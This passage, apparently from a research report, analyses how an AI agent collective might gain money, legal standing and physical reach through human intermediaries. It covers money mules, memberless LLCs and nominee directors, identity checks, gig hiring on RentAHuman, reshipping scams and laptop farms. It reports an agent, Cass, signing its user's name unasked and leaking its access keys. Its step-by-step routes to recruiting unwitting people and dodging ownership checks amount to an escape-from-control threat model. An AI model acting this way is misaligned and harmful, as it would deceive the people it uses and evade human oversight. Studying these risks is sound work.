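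Kingston and colleagues used a very different source and found a similar link with money trouble. For their study, the credit agency Experian analysed 72,000 records of known British mules. Almost two thirds were in the lowest 30% of the population by income, and more than half had poor or very poor credit. The records cover only mules who were caught, and getting caught can itself damage a person's credit. The six mules interviewed for the study had also often become mules through friends. They received £25 to £250 per transaction, if they were paid at all.

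### Who responds to strangers

To measure how many young people respond to a recruiter they don't know, the Dutch researchers Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt placed fake recruitment advertisements on Instagram for users aged 18 to 25 (*Understanding cybercrime involvement*). All three advertisements offered money for the use of a bank card, but each made a different claim, either that the sums were large, that other people had done it before, or that it was legal. Each ran both among ordinary posts and in Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts, which made six combinations. Instagram wouldn't let the researchers assign individual users at random, so they randomly assigned postcode areas instead.

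The advertisements ran for 19 days in December 2021 and another 19 days in February 2022. The first campaign was set to reach as many people as possible on Instagram, and 136 of 55,160 users (0.25%) clicked. The second was set to get as many clicks as possible, and 770 of 37,803 users (2.04%) clicked. The highest click rate, 2.93%, came from the second campaign's Stories advertisements that promised large sums.

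The eightfold difference between the campaigns reflects both more viewings per user and more clicks per viewing. In the second campaign, Instagram's software favoured users who seemed likely to click and could show them the advertisement repeatedly. Each user saw it about four times on average, compared with once in the first campaign, while clicks per viewing only doubled. Most of the increase was therefore associated with repetition, although the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the choice of users.

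In both campaigns, the promises of large sums and of legality drew more clicks than the line about other people. The clicks on the legality claim suggest that some users would have avoided something they knew was a crime. If so, part of the audience could be deceived as well as tempted.

Clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller step than making a bank transfer. It takes almost no effort, and here it led only to a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign. Some people presumably clicked out of curiosity or by accident, and some of the accounts may have been bots. Bekkers and colleagues say they don't know why people clicked. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how many young people would become mules. It isn't an upper limit either, because a real recruiter would talk to the people who clicked, and some people who ignore an advertisement would say yes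 to a friend.

Kingston and colleagues report on a British fraud-prevention event for university students, 95% of whom said they would turn down an approach from a social media contact. In a mock recruitment exercise that asked for more than a click, 20 of 30 students submitted their information anyway. After they watched a film about money mules, only 2 of 30 did. By then the students knew what the organisers were looking for, so the drop is weak evidence of how they would behave a month later. The first result is more interesting because it suggests that people are bad at predicting how they will respond.

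The best Dutch figures on young people's experience of mule recruitment come from a survey by Bekkers, Van Houten and Spithoven of more than 3,000 people aged 16 to 25. Almost 10% said that a recruiter had approached them at some point, and fewer than 1% said they had been mules. Taken at face value, this means that at most about one in ten of those approached become mules.

That ratio is rough. Students recruited most of the respondents from their own social circles (Bekkers, Spithoven and colleagues, 2025, *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime*), and some people may not have wanted to admit involvement in a survey sent by an acquaintance. More importantly, people can report only what they recognise. Before her sixth day, Linda would have said that she had never met a recruiter or been a mule. Surveys like this probably miss many unwitting mules, who matter most here.

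### What an AI recruiter would change

An AI agent could take over much of a recruiter's work, but it isn't obvious that this would produce many more mules.

Finding interested people is already cheap. The second Instagram campaign cost about €6 per click, while Krebs estimated that a mule was worth a little under $10,000 to a gang. Even if only one in a hundred of those who clicked went on to move money, the advertising would cost about €600 per mule. Winning people over is harder, and an agent would save a lot of that labour. One mule whom Kingston and colleagues interviewed came to trust his recruiter because the man phoned at the same time every day and answered all his questions. A human recruiter can do that for only a handful of people, but agents could do it for thousands, in whatever language each of them speaks best, and could keep it up with those who take two months to decide.

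Agents could also pose as a group of people who back up a false story. "Kathryn" thought she had a job in digital marketing. When she began to have doubts, her recruiter added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who told her not to worry. She eventually borrowed £40,000 to put into the scheme and couldn't get it back. Presumably several people wrote those messages, or one person kept track of several characters, but a collective of agents could play all the employees in such a group.

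Cheaper recruitment would probably attract more recruiters, though, reducing the gains. Florêncio and Herley point out that almost anyone can take up stealing passwords, so newcomers keep arriving until it pays no better than other work, while banks and software companies improve their defences in response. Mule recruitment would probably follow a similar pattern, with more people learning about fake employers as messages from them became more common.

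Prior acquaintance is harder for an agent to replace. Luuk Bekkers, the criminologist who led the Dutch work, says in an interview for Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender* that networks for financial cybercrime almost always grow out of one neighbourhood. The core members often grew up together, and they look for mules in places such as parks and homeless shelters. An agent has no neighbourhood, though it could become somebody's online friend, which would fall within the 80% in the Home Office survey. It couldn't be the colleague at the next desk for whom Andrea moved £300,000, so it would have to get that colleague to ask her.

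A more persuasive recruiter also doesn't make an account last longer, because banks react to the transfers regardless of how the account holder was recruited. All nine people in the Home Office interviews were involved for less than a month, but an agent collective renting a workshop for a year would need an account that worked the whole time. If its money were honestly earned, the collective might keep an account longer than a fraud gang could, since no victim would report a theft. The evidence on mules probably overstates how quickly a bank would close such an account, but no study has tested this.

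Finally, a mule can keep the money. An agent can't sue for it, and an owner who wanted to stay hidden wouldn't. None of these studies counts how often mules do this, but recruiters clearly worry about losing control of them. Josh's contacts reminded him that they knew where he lived, but he called the police and blocked them. A support worker told Jeffreson and colleagues that a gang had stabbed a young man when he refused further work. An agent could send the same threats Josh received, but it would have to hire someone to carry them out. Some recruiters reduce the risk by taking over the login, as Harry's did, but the account is still in the mule's name, so the mule can have the bank freeze it.

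## Signatures, companies and legal standing

A company can hold an account, sign a lease and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when its staff leave. An AI agent that controlled a company would therefore depend much less on the goodwill of any one person, such as a money mule. Legal scholars have argued since 2014 about whether software could control a company with no human in charge.

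### Contracts made by software

An agent can already make contracts for whoever runs it, without needing a company. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets two programs form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

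That condition requires someone who can be legally bound. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares users of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, to principals in agency law, who are bound by what their agents do within their authority.

Operators have tried to disclaim responsibility for their software, with little success. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs had no knowledge of their own.

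An agent can also act in its operator's name in ways the operator did not intend. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media accounts and a payment card. Fry's team told Cass to report a pothole in London. Cass filed a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. It later designed a mug and opened an online shop, which sold nothing.

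Cass used Fry's name on the letter and the team's card for spending. A letter to a politician isn't legally binding, but an agent that signs one unasked might also sign an order form, and the supplier would probably expect Fry to pay. An agent can also give a stranger the means to act in its user's name. Fry, posing as an engineer called George, persuaded Cass to hand over its passwords and access keys, which Cass then posted on a public website.

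Some legal acts, such as swearing an affidavit or making a will, require a human. An AI agent also can't own property or be a party to a court case, but a company can do both.

### Companies without members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company whose owners, called members, have great freedom to write its internal rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that this freedom lets anyone give software the practical powers of a legal person. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

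1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

Legally, the software is still only property, but it decides what the company does. It doesn't have to be intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer if someone sued, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default.

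The main objection is to the fourth step. The lawyer Matt Scherer argues that courts wouldn't let a company continue without members, and that the relevant statutes allow this only for brief periods. Bayern answers with a variation in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so that each company's only member is the other company.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the memberless version works but accepts the version with two companies, and extends the argument to other types of entity. Bayern had thought that a corporation was unsuitable because it needs human directors. LoPucki tested this by registering a Delaware corporation whose charter put an LLC in charge instead of a board, and the state granted the charter. This is fairly weak evidence, because a judge might not uphold a charter that a registry has accepted,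 and a human law professor was behind this company.

LoPucki also found that company types in eight places outside the United States were generally less accommodating. All eight required an owner from the start, though another company could fill that role, and six required a human in at least one post. LoPucki concludes that in most of those six, the human could just follow instructions. Britain, for example, required one human director, but two companies serving as directors could outvote that person.

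### Would it hold up?

Bayern replies to Scherer that only one state's courts need to accept the arrangement, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state that chartered it. He adds that single-owner companies also once looked like a loophole and are now ordinary. A founder could also keep human members but require so many approvals for any change that the members could never overrule the software.

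Scherer seems to have the stronger argument about how a judge would treat a company with no members. Two companies that own each other are harder to challenge, though a judge could still see the arrangement as a trick to get around the membership rule. But a judge can rule only if someone brings a case, and few people have a reason to sue a company that pays its bills. Such a company might last for years despite its doubtful legal standing, provided that banks and landlords would deal with it.

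Bayern also points out that software can already do most of these things if one willing human or company acts for it. LoPucki thinks removing the human is still dangerous, because the police can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure too.

LoPucki's explanation of why software would use a company is more relevant to unwitting intermediaries. A false human identity involves fraud from the beginning, and business partners expect to keep seeing the same person. A company can send a different person each time without arousing suspicion. An employee who meets a landlord on the company's behalf may believe it is an ordinary employer.

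### Attempts and proposals in 2026

In May 2026 a start-up called ClawBank announced that its agent, Manfred, had formed a US company, obtained a tax number and opened an insured bank account. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) celebrates this as the work of an AI agent alone but also gives good reasons to doubt that. The tax form requires a "responsible party" who is a natural person, and the bank needs identity documents from the people behind a business account. Either a human's name was on the forms or the forms were inaccurate, and ClawBank had not explained which. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* attributes to ClawBank the claim that this was a first.

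The most likely explanation is that a human supplied a name and the agent did the paperwork. This would fit the view of Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who said AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, according to Government Technology. It would also resemble a service that *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) advertises for the company Meow, in which an agent walks a human operator through forming an LLC and opening its account. Forming the company takes about fifteen minutes. The operator still has to be there, but one person could now front for many more companies.

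Delaware may go further by creating an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Under the proposal, the company's single member, a person or another company, would have to give it enough capital but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity, and it could not engage in banking. A committee that includes the state's Attorney General would decide which companies to admit, officials could suspend them, and the programme would end after 30 months.

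Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies was still a proposal in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described an unresolved question about transparency. Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators won't consider the plan until 2027. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the governor for documents about it in October. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has some doubt about whether the plan's protection from debts would work.

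Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will move offshore, out of any court's reach, if they have no legal way to operate. That may be true of businesses that want to be respectable, but an agent collective with something to hide would have no reason to apply for a scheme that requires it to announce itself, keep a log and answer to the Attorney General.

Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws don't obviously affect Bayern's method, in which the company, not the software, is the legal person. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly comes closer to affecting it, because the bill would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. But it would not clearly apply to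 a human director who does whatever an AI agent says.

### People who lend their names

Clients can already hire a nominee director, who is officially in charge of a company but has agreed, openly or tacitly, to follow someone else's instructions. LoPucki quotes standard contracts under which the nominee acts on the client's instructions and resigns on request. Some nominees also sign a power of attorney that lets the client act for them. The law nearly everywhere requires directors to use their own judgement in the company's interests, but LoPucki finds that obedience is common anyway.

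The Guardian reported in 2012 that two people were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could give each company at most half an hour. Nominees on that scale can't know much about what their companies do, but they do know that somebody else is in control, so they are not unwitting in the way that Linda the translator was. They are more like the worker who would rather not ask about the envelope, because not knowing the client's business is more or less part of the service.

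Straw owners, who hold shares in their own names for somebody else, also seem to know at least that they are standing in. Investigators consulted for the World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011), which LoPucki cites, said that front men other than professional providers usually confess when police confront them, which suggests that they knew something about the arrangement. But this evidence covers only front men whom the police found, and those who understood less may have had less to confess. Even a full confession might be less useful if the client were an AI agent, because the front man could hand over messages but might have no human to name.

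People can also become directors without knowing it. In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a British company and listed Vince Cable, then business minister, as a director without his knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to show that Companies House, the UK's company registry, didn't check the details it was given, but a court fined him in 2018.

An AI agent could probably hire a nominee without an elaborate lie, since nominees are used to taking written instructions from clients they have never met. The provider might ask who the client is, but LoPucki describes research, now old, in which it was easy to form companies through such providers around the world without meaningful proof of identity.

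### The checks in the way

Banks are the most serious obstacle to a company without humans. Under US rules in force since 2018, a company that opens an account must generally name every individual who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The bank must verify their identities. Two companies that own each other may have no individual owners to report, but they still need a person to name as the manager. Bayern's structure might therefore satisfy company law but be unable to open a bank account without a nominee.

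Registers of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company, could provide another check. LoPucki argues that an AI-run company required to name its beneficial owner would have to either admit that it had none or commit fraud by inventing one. Probably no American state required companies to name their beneficial owners when LoPucki was writing.

The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to fill this gap by requiring most small companies, from January 2024, to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. BlockEden.xyz lists the Act among Manfred's legal problems, but companies formed in the US were still exempt in May 2026. An AI-run American company could therefore avoid disclosing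 its owners to FinCEN without filing false information.

Each company in Delaware must have a registered agent, usually a firm, to receive its official papers. An amendment summarised by BillTrack50 (2025) requires these agents to verify the identity of their contacts at LLCs, but a contact can be an employee who only passes on the post.

Britain has moved in the opposite direction from FinCEN. Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to prove their identity. The same requirement covers people with significant control, which usually means owning more than 25% of the company. Existing directors had until November 2026 to comply. This should make it much harder to do what Brewer did, because Cable would have had to verify his identity himself.

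Identity checks are much less effective against willing nominees, who can pass them honestly. British law targets the people behind nominees by treating anyone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow as a "shadow director", whom the company must disclose. The definition covers only a "person", so an AI agent that gave the instructions would not count, though its operator might, if investigators could find one.

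## Physical reach: people paid to act in the world

A company can rent a workshop, but a person still has to collect the keys. An AI agent that needs someone to do this can look on RentAHuman, a hiring site where one agent advertised for a person to meet someone called David in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it with his co-founder, Patricia Tani, on 1 February 2026.

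The site is new, and most of the people on it have probably never had a job through it. Two older kinds of fraud, in which people forwarded parcels or hosted laptops at home, are better evidence of what people will do for a client they never meet.

### How an agent hires someone

An agent can use RentAHuman without clicking through its web pages. The site has an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other programs, and a connection for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. Through either one, an agent can search for people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can then message one of them, or post a task and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photograph, and the client approves it.

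The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first tasks. One client offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another paid $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing. A third wanted someone to pick up a registered package from a downtown post office.

### What was on offer in the first weeks

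On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the site's 303 publicly visible postings, all from the previous 16 days. Clients had submitted 204 through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP.

Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two groups, 99 postings in total, programmatic, meaning that software submitted them. The client may still not be an autonomous agent. A person can write ten job descriptions and submit them with a short script, with no AI involved, or can tell a chatbot to post a particular job. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser would look like a person using the website.

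At least some of the 99 postings appear to have been automated. About 42% came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of the postings from the website. One account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Some postings told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the computer using it, so the results could never have reached the client. A person checking the text would probably have noticed. But a script would leave the same traces as an agent that had decided on its own to hire someone. Mehta and Deshkumar describe their figure of 33% as a lower limit, which it may well be for automated posting, but it isn't a lower limit for hiring by autonomous agents.

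Workers had even less information. Each posting carries a label for the type of client. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 sent by programs, so workers couldn't use it to tell whether a person or a program had sent a posting.

The median pay was $25 per worker, after Mehta and Deshkumar had removed two joke postings that offered about a million dollars each. Their abstract presents this as the price of abusive work, but it is the median for everything on the site. Most of the abusive work was cheaper. The two researchers sorted the postings independently, disagreed about only 24 of them, and ended up with six classes of abuse:

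| Class | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Standing in for someone at job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to check its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with a one-time password |
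| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Reconnaissance is the largest class, and the one for which "abuse" is the most doubtful description. Seven of its twelve postings came from an automated service called GroundAssist and were for phoning a public library to ask when it was open. Mehta and Deshkumar also count the Pepsi delivery as reconnaissance. Calling a library is harmless unless the client is planning something, and a worker can't tell that from the posting. Another posting, for finding a named individual in San Francisco and making contact in person, is much harder to excuse.

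The six classes add up to 35 postings, or 33 without double-counting the two that belong to two classes. But Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 abusive postings when they tested a set of screening rules on the same data, and they don't explain the difference. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 17%, and even the lower figure includes the library calls.

Only 14 postings required someone to be at a particular place. (Mehta and Deshkumar give this as 8.3%, which fits the 168 postings that were still open better than all 303.) Nearly everything else, including most of the abuse, was work people could do from home, so the study is often more informative about the use of people's accounts and identities than about hiring people to act in person.

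### Many applicants and few jobs

Clients filled very few of the places they advertised. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places, because a client could use one posting to recruit hundreds of people to follow the same Instagram page. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 postings (97.4%) were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, since they also list 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 looks like a count of filled places, which would be 2.4% of the total. Elsewhere they put the fill rate at 0.8%.

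The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953, the second of which matches its breakdown by channel. Even the smaller total averages about 100 applications per posting, though a few very popular postings raise that average, and the median was 29.

Some people may have done work without being accepted for the job. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients do this systematically, since 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed showed no filled places. One unpaid task is weak evidence for that, and some clients may have closed a posting because they changed their minds or paid someone outside the site. If they are right, though, an agent could get strangers to do small favours without having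 any money.

Journalists had a similar experience. A reporter earned nothing from the work described in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Becher reports that Reece Rogers of Wired got no response from agents even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. (Both accounts may describe the same two days, since Wired and Ars Technica share an owner and articles.) When Rogers did hear from clients, the work was often publicity for AI start-ups, whose founders were closely managing the supposedly autonomous agents. Becher also cites Business Insider's reporting on listings that looked like cryptocurrency scams.

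In March the site had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active tasks, according to Becher. The 11,300 may be a count of places rather than tasks, because the total on the site's homepage on 20 February equalled the number of places in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample. Tani told reporters that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. If so, at most about one in 100 registered workers had completed a job.

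The site may also have earned more at first from people who wanted jobs than from agents who offered them. Liteplo's biography in *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, mentions $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, and the only subscription Becher mentions is the $9.99 a month that workers pay for a verified account. About 2,000 such subscriptions would account for the whole sum.

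RentAHuman was still operating in early December, when it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though creating a profile is free and doesn't show that anyone is available for work. Its homepage didn't list the number of completed jobs. The site had also begun to sell ready-made services, including sign campaigns, design comparisons, data collection and app tests, and it was aimed at human clients at least as much as at agents. Most tasks are short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), published in October.

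The company, which has a team of three, says in its Y Combinator profile that it has also handled more physical jobs, such as filming household chores to train robots, taking photographs in shops and picking up supplies. These claims are believable, but filming chores for a robotics company is very different from taking part in a conspiracy. So far, RentAHuman is good evidence that software can find willing people, but weak evidence that it can get much done through them.

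### Reshipping mules

People were doing physical work for clients they knew only through a website long before any AI agent could hire them. In a reshipping scam, a thief uses a stolen credit card to buy goods such as a laptop from an American shop. Many shops won't send goods to countries with a lot of card fraud, so the thief has the laptop sent to an American home. The person who lives there, called a reshipping mule, repacks it, sticks on a label the thief supplied and posts it abroad.

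In *Drops for Stuff* (2015), Hao, Borgolte and colleagues worked with the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service to analyse records from seven websites that ran such scams between 2010 and 2015. The sites looked like those of ordinary logistics companies and advertised work-from-home jobs. Their operators recruited the mules and rented them out to thieves. The busiest site handled 5,996 parcels in nine months through 881 mules, or about seven per mule.

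The thieves lacked an ordinary address with somebody at home, and the operators charged a lot for access to a mule who had one. One operator took up to half the value of the goods, so a thief who bought a $1,000 MacBook would owe the site $400 to $500. Another charged $50 to $70 per parcel. Hao and colleagues conclude that stolen cards would be worth little without this service. Florêncio and Herley make a similar argument about passwords and money mules.

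The mules apparently got nothing. One site promised $2,500 a month, with the first payment after a month, but operators typically dropped each mule after about 30 days. One mule asked on day 2 and again on day 30 when the first cheque would come. On day 35 the operator told the mule to ship all the remaining parcels to get the money. The mule asked again on day 36, and the operator never replied. Hao and colleagues found similar complaints and no message showing that any mule had received a payment. At the busiest site, where the average parcel was worth about $825, a typical mule forwarded more than $5,000 worth of goods for free.

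These messages are also some of the best evidence that the mules thought they had a real job. Someone who knows they are handling stolen goods is unlikely to work for a month without pay and then ask politely about payday. There were warning signs. The parcels arrived in other people's names, and some mules grew suspicious when post office clerks asked where they had got their labels. Hao and colleagues could not measure how many mules realized the goods were stolen and kept working.

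Their estimate of the size of the whole business, $1.8 billion a year, has travelled widely and is much weaker than the rest of the paper. It relies on a method that biologists use to count fish. You catch some fish, mark them, put them back and make a second catch. If a tenth of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake. Hao and colleagues did this with the names of cardholders whose cards the thieves had used. Over the same seven months, one site had 761 of them and another had 3,569, and three names appeared at both. This gives:

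761 × 3,569 ÷ 3 × 12/7 ≈ 1.55 million cardholders a year

Multiplying by an average loss of $1,157 gives $1.8 billion. But the total would have been $2.7 billion with two shared names and $1.3 billion with four. The method also assumes that a card used at one site is as likely as any other card to be used at the other. If most thieves stick to one site, few cards will appear at both and the estimate will be too high. The figures for individual sites, $1.8 million to $7.3 million a year, are more trustworthy because they come from logs of actual parcels.

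An AI agent could do most of what the operators did. Hundreds of mules received, opened, photographed and posted parcels without ever meeting anyone. Their only contact with the operator was a messaging system built into the website, so a program could easily have sent their instructions.

Theft by mules is one part of the scheme that would be harder for an agent to handle. Mules stole often enough that operators offered their customers, the thieves who sent the parcels, compensation of up to 15% of a stolen parcel's value. The operators could absorb these losses because the parcels were interchangeable. An agent collective that needed one particular machine part would have a bigger problem if the mule kept it.

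The other is collecting the goods. At the three sites whose labels Hao and colleagues could read, at least 85% of the parcels went to Moscow and its surroundings, where the thieves could pick them up. A collective without a human partner would need another intermediary at the destination, one who would do more than pass the parcel on.

### The laptop hosts

Since about 2020, Americans have also been paid to keep laptops in their homes for North Korean computer programmers, sometimes without knowing that the programmers are North Korean. The programmers apply for remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. A company that hires one of them sends a work laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's house. The host plugs it in and the programmer controls it from abroad, so the employee seems to be working in the United States. A home with many of these laptops is called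 a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Litchfield Park, Arizona. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and a judge sentenced her that July to 102 months in prison. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get work at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home, and she had sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad.

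Besides keeping the laptops plugged in, Chapman installed software, helped the programmers log in, and labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity that went with it. She also forged signatures on payroll cheques and passed the wages on through her own bank accounts. Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* that she had so much to do at one point that she hired two assistants. Her fees came to $176,850 over about three years, or roughly $59,000 a year. In total, she received about 1% of what the programmers made.

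It is less clear what she knew, and when. According to WYSU's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025), somebody contacted her through LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. Her lawyers said that she didn't at first understand how serious or illegal the work was, and that once she did, she kept going to pay for her mother's cancer treatment. They had good reason to make the first claim, since it could help shorten her sentence. The second is an admission that would make her complicit by the end, even if she wasn't at the start.

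Chapman also told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. That may be true, but she was still guilty of the crimes she admitted, because they didn't depend on who her clients were. She knew the workers were using other people's names.

Since 2025, prosecutors have convicted at least seven Americans of helping the programmers, according to *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026). The longest sentence that the article mentions, nine years, went to Kejia Wang of New Jersey, who took part in a scheme that the Justice Department says involved more than 100 companies and at least 80 stolen identities.

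Other helpers are less deeply involved. In 2024, investigators who work with Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX set up a fake employer to attract North Korean applicants. One candidate claimed on video calls to be a Texan but seemed to know nothing about Texas. The investigators asked him to come in and prove his identity, expecting him to disappear. A different man, a young man called David, turned up with a genuine government ID in the right name, signed the papers and passed the check. When the investigators were ready to send the laptop, "David" asked them to post it to Minnesota, where a man called Aaron accepted it and set it up.

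Barnhart guesses that David was a poor student doing a side job he might not have understood. David told Gerut that someone had stolen his identity, and that he had found ten jobs in his name going back to when he was 19. Aaron said he knew nothing about a laptop. No court has examined either man's account, and Barnhart has found that people who look like victims sometimes turn out to enjoy the work. The visit still shows that people an employer has never met can get a real person to appear with real documents at a specified place and time. The employer's checks had assumed that only a genuine applicant could do this.

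In early 2026, after whatever David and Aaron had agreed to was over, an investigator found both listed as board members of a front company that supplied technology workers. People who lend their names have a hard time taking them back, and may not know that anyone is still using them.

### What is easy to buy and what is not

The easiest thing to buy is a short task that almost anyone could do and prove with a photograph. RentAHuman's clients had far more applicants than they could use for such tasks, often at $10 or less. People willing to do them therefore don't seem to be scarce in the way that money mules are, at least in places with many registered workers. But applying is much easier than turning up, and the study has no data on how often people did what they had promised.

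Acts that depend on a particular person's identity cost more. The interview stand-ins on RentAHuman were to be paid $60 an hour, and the Americans who sit in offices or take drug tests for North Korean programmers receive a share of a salary. These people lend both their bodies and their legal names, which exposes them to prosecution. They also have to know that they are pretending to be someone else's employee, or that someone else is pretending to be them, so they probably couldn't do this work unwittingly.

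People who don't understand the arrangement are harder to keep in it for long. The reshipping mules lasted about a month, partly because the operators refused to pay them. Chapman lasted three years, but she received a steady income and came to know a great deal. By then she had dozens of laptops in her house, each labelled with a stranger's name. Anyone who stays in a scheme for years sees more of it, so a collective that needed a workshop caretaker would have to find an incurious one, deceive them with a story that fitted everything they saw, or pay someone who knew. Court cases may exaggerate this problem, because prosecutors choose people whose knowledge they can prove. Someone who has kept one laptop in a spare room for years, believing it belongs to a friend's employer, would be much less likely to appear in court records.

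Long arrangements also take effort to maintain. Mitchell Green, another researcher Gerut quotes, says that North Korean programmers sometimes spend months getting to know an American helper, and have helped with homework. An AI agent could supply this kind of attention with little effort, as it could with money mules.

Skilled physical work is almost absent from these cases. RentAHuman's early postings included skilled jobs, but mostly ones that people do at a computer. One account offered $90 for a 3D model of a robot's outer shell, in a posting written as if by an AI that wanted a body. An electrician who wires a workshop, by contrast, has to know what machines will run there, because the wiring depends on them, and could lose their licence if the job is illegal. The electrician might still not learn what the machines are for, but would know much more about the project than someone who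 carries an envelope, and would be better able to recognise that something was wrong.

Judgement is probably the hardest thing to buy from someone who doesn't know the purpose of the work. Reshipping needed very little, because the mules did the same few things with every parcel. But suppose a worker goes to collect a machine and the seller has a slightly different model. Whether to accept it depends on what the machine is for. The worker can send the agent a photograph and wait for an answer, which works well for a single question about one machine. It works less well when the problem is urgent, such as a leaking pipe, or when the worker doesn't ask because they don't realise the difference matters.

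RentAHuman says it is testing this kind of ongoing work at an AI-managed laundromat, partly to learn how agents handle problems. Its Y Combinator profile gives no results. Given what Rogers found about the site's first clients, it would be useful to know how often the humans in charge have had to step in.

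## Trust: reputation, vouching and persuasion

Some favours are hard to buy because their value depends on who does them. A landlord may skip the usual checks on a newcomer if a tenant of ten years vouches for them, but not if the person vouching was hired online that morning.

This kind of trust is a resource, because a person's word, record or position can make others less cautious. It also lasts longer than some other resources. A bank may freeze a money mule's account after one transfer, but a respected colleague can recommend several people before any recommendation goes wrong. People who vouch for someone risk their own reputation, which is partly why others believe them. An unwitting voucher can be especially convincing because they mean what they say.

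### Real people and invented ones

An AI agent with no reputation can ask a real person to vouch for it, or for someone it works through. The person's record is real, so it survives checking. If the agent asks a tenant to vouch for someone to a landlord, for example, the landlord can phone the tenant to check the reference. But the tenant can also ask questions, refuse, or have second thoughts and phone the landlord.

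An invented person never refuses, but has no past. Anyone who looks may find an account that somebody opened last week.

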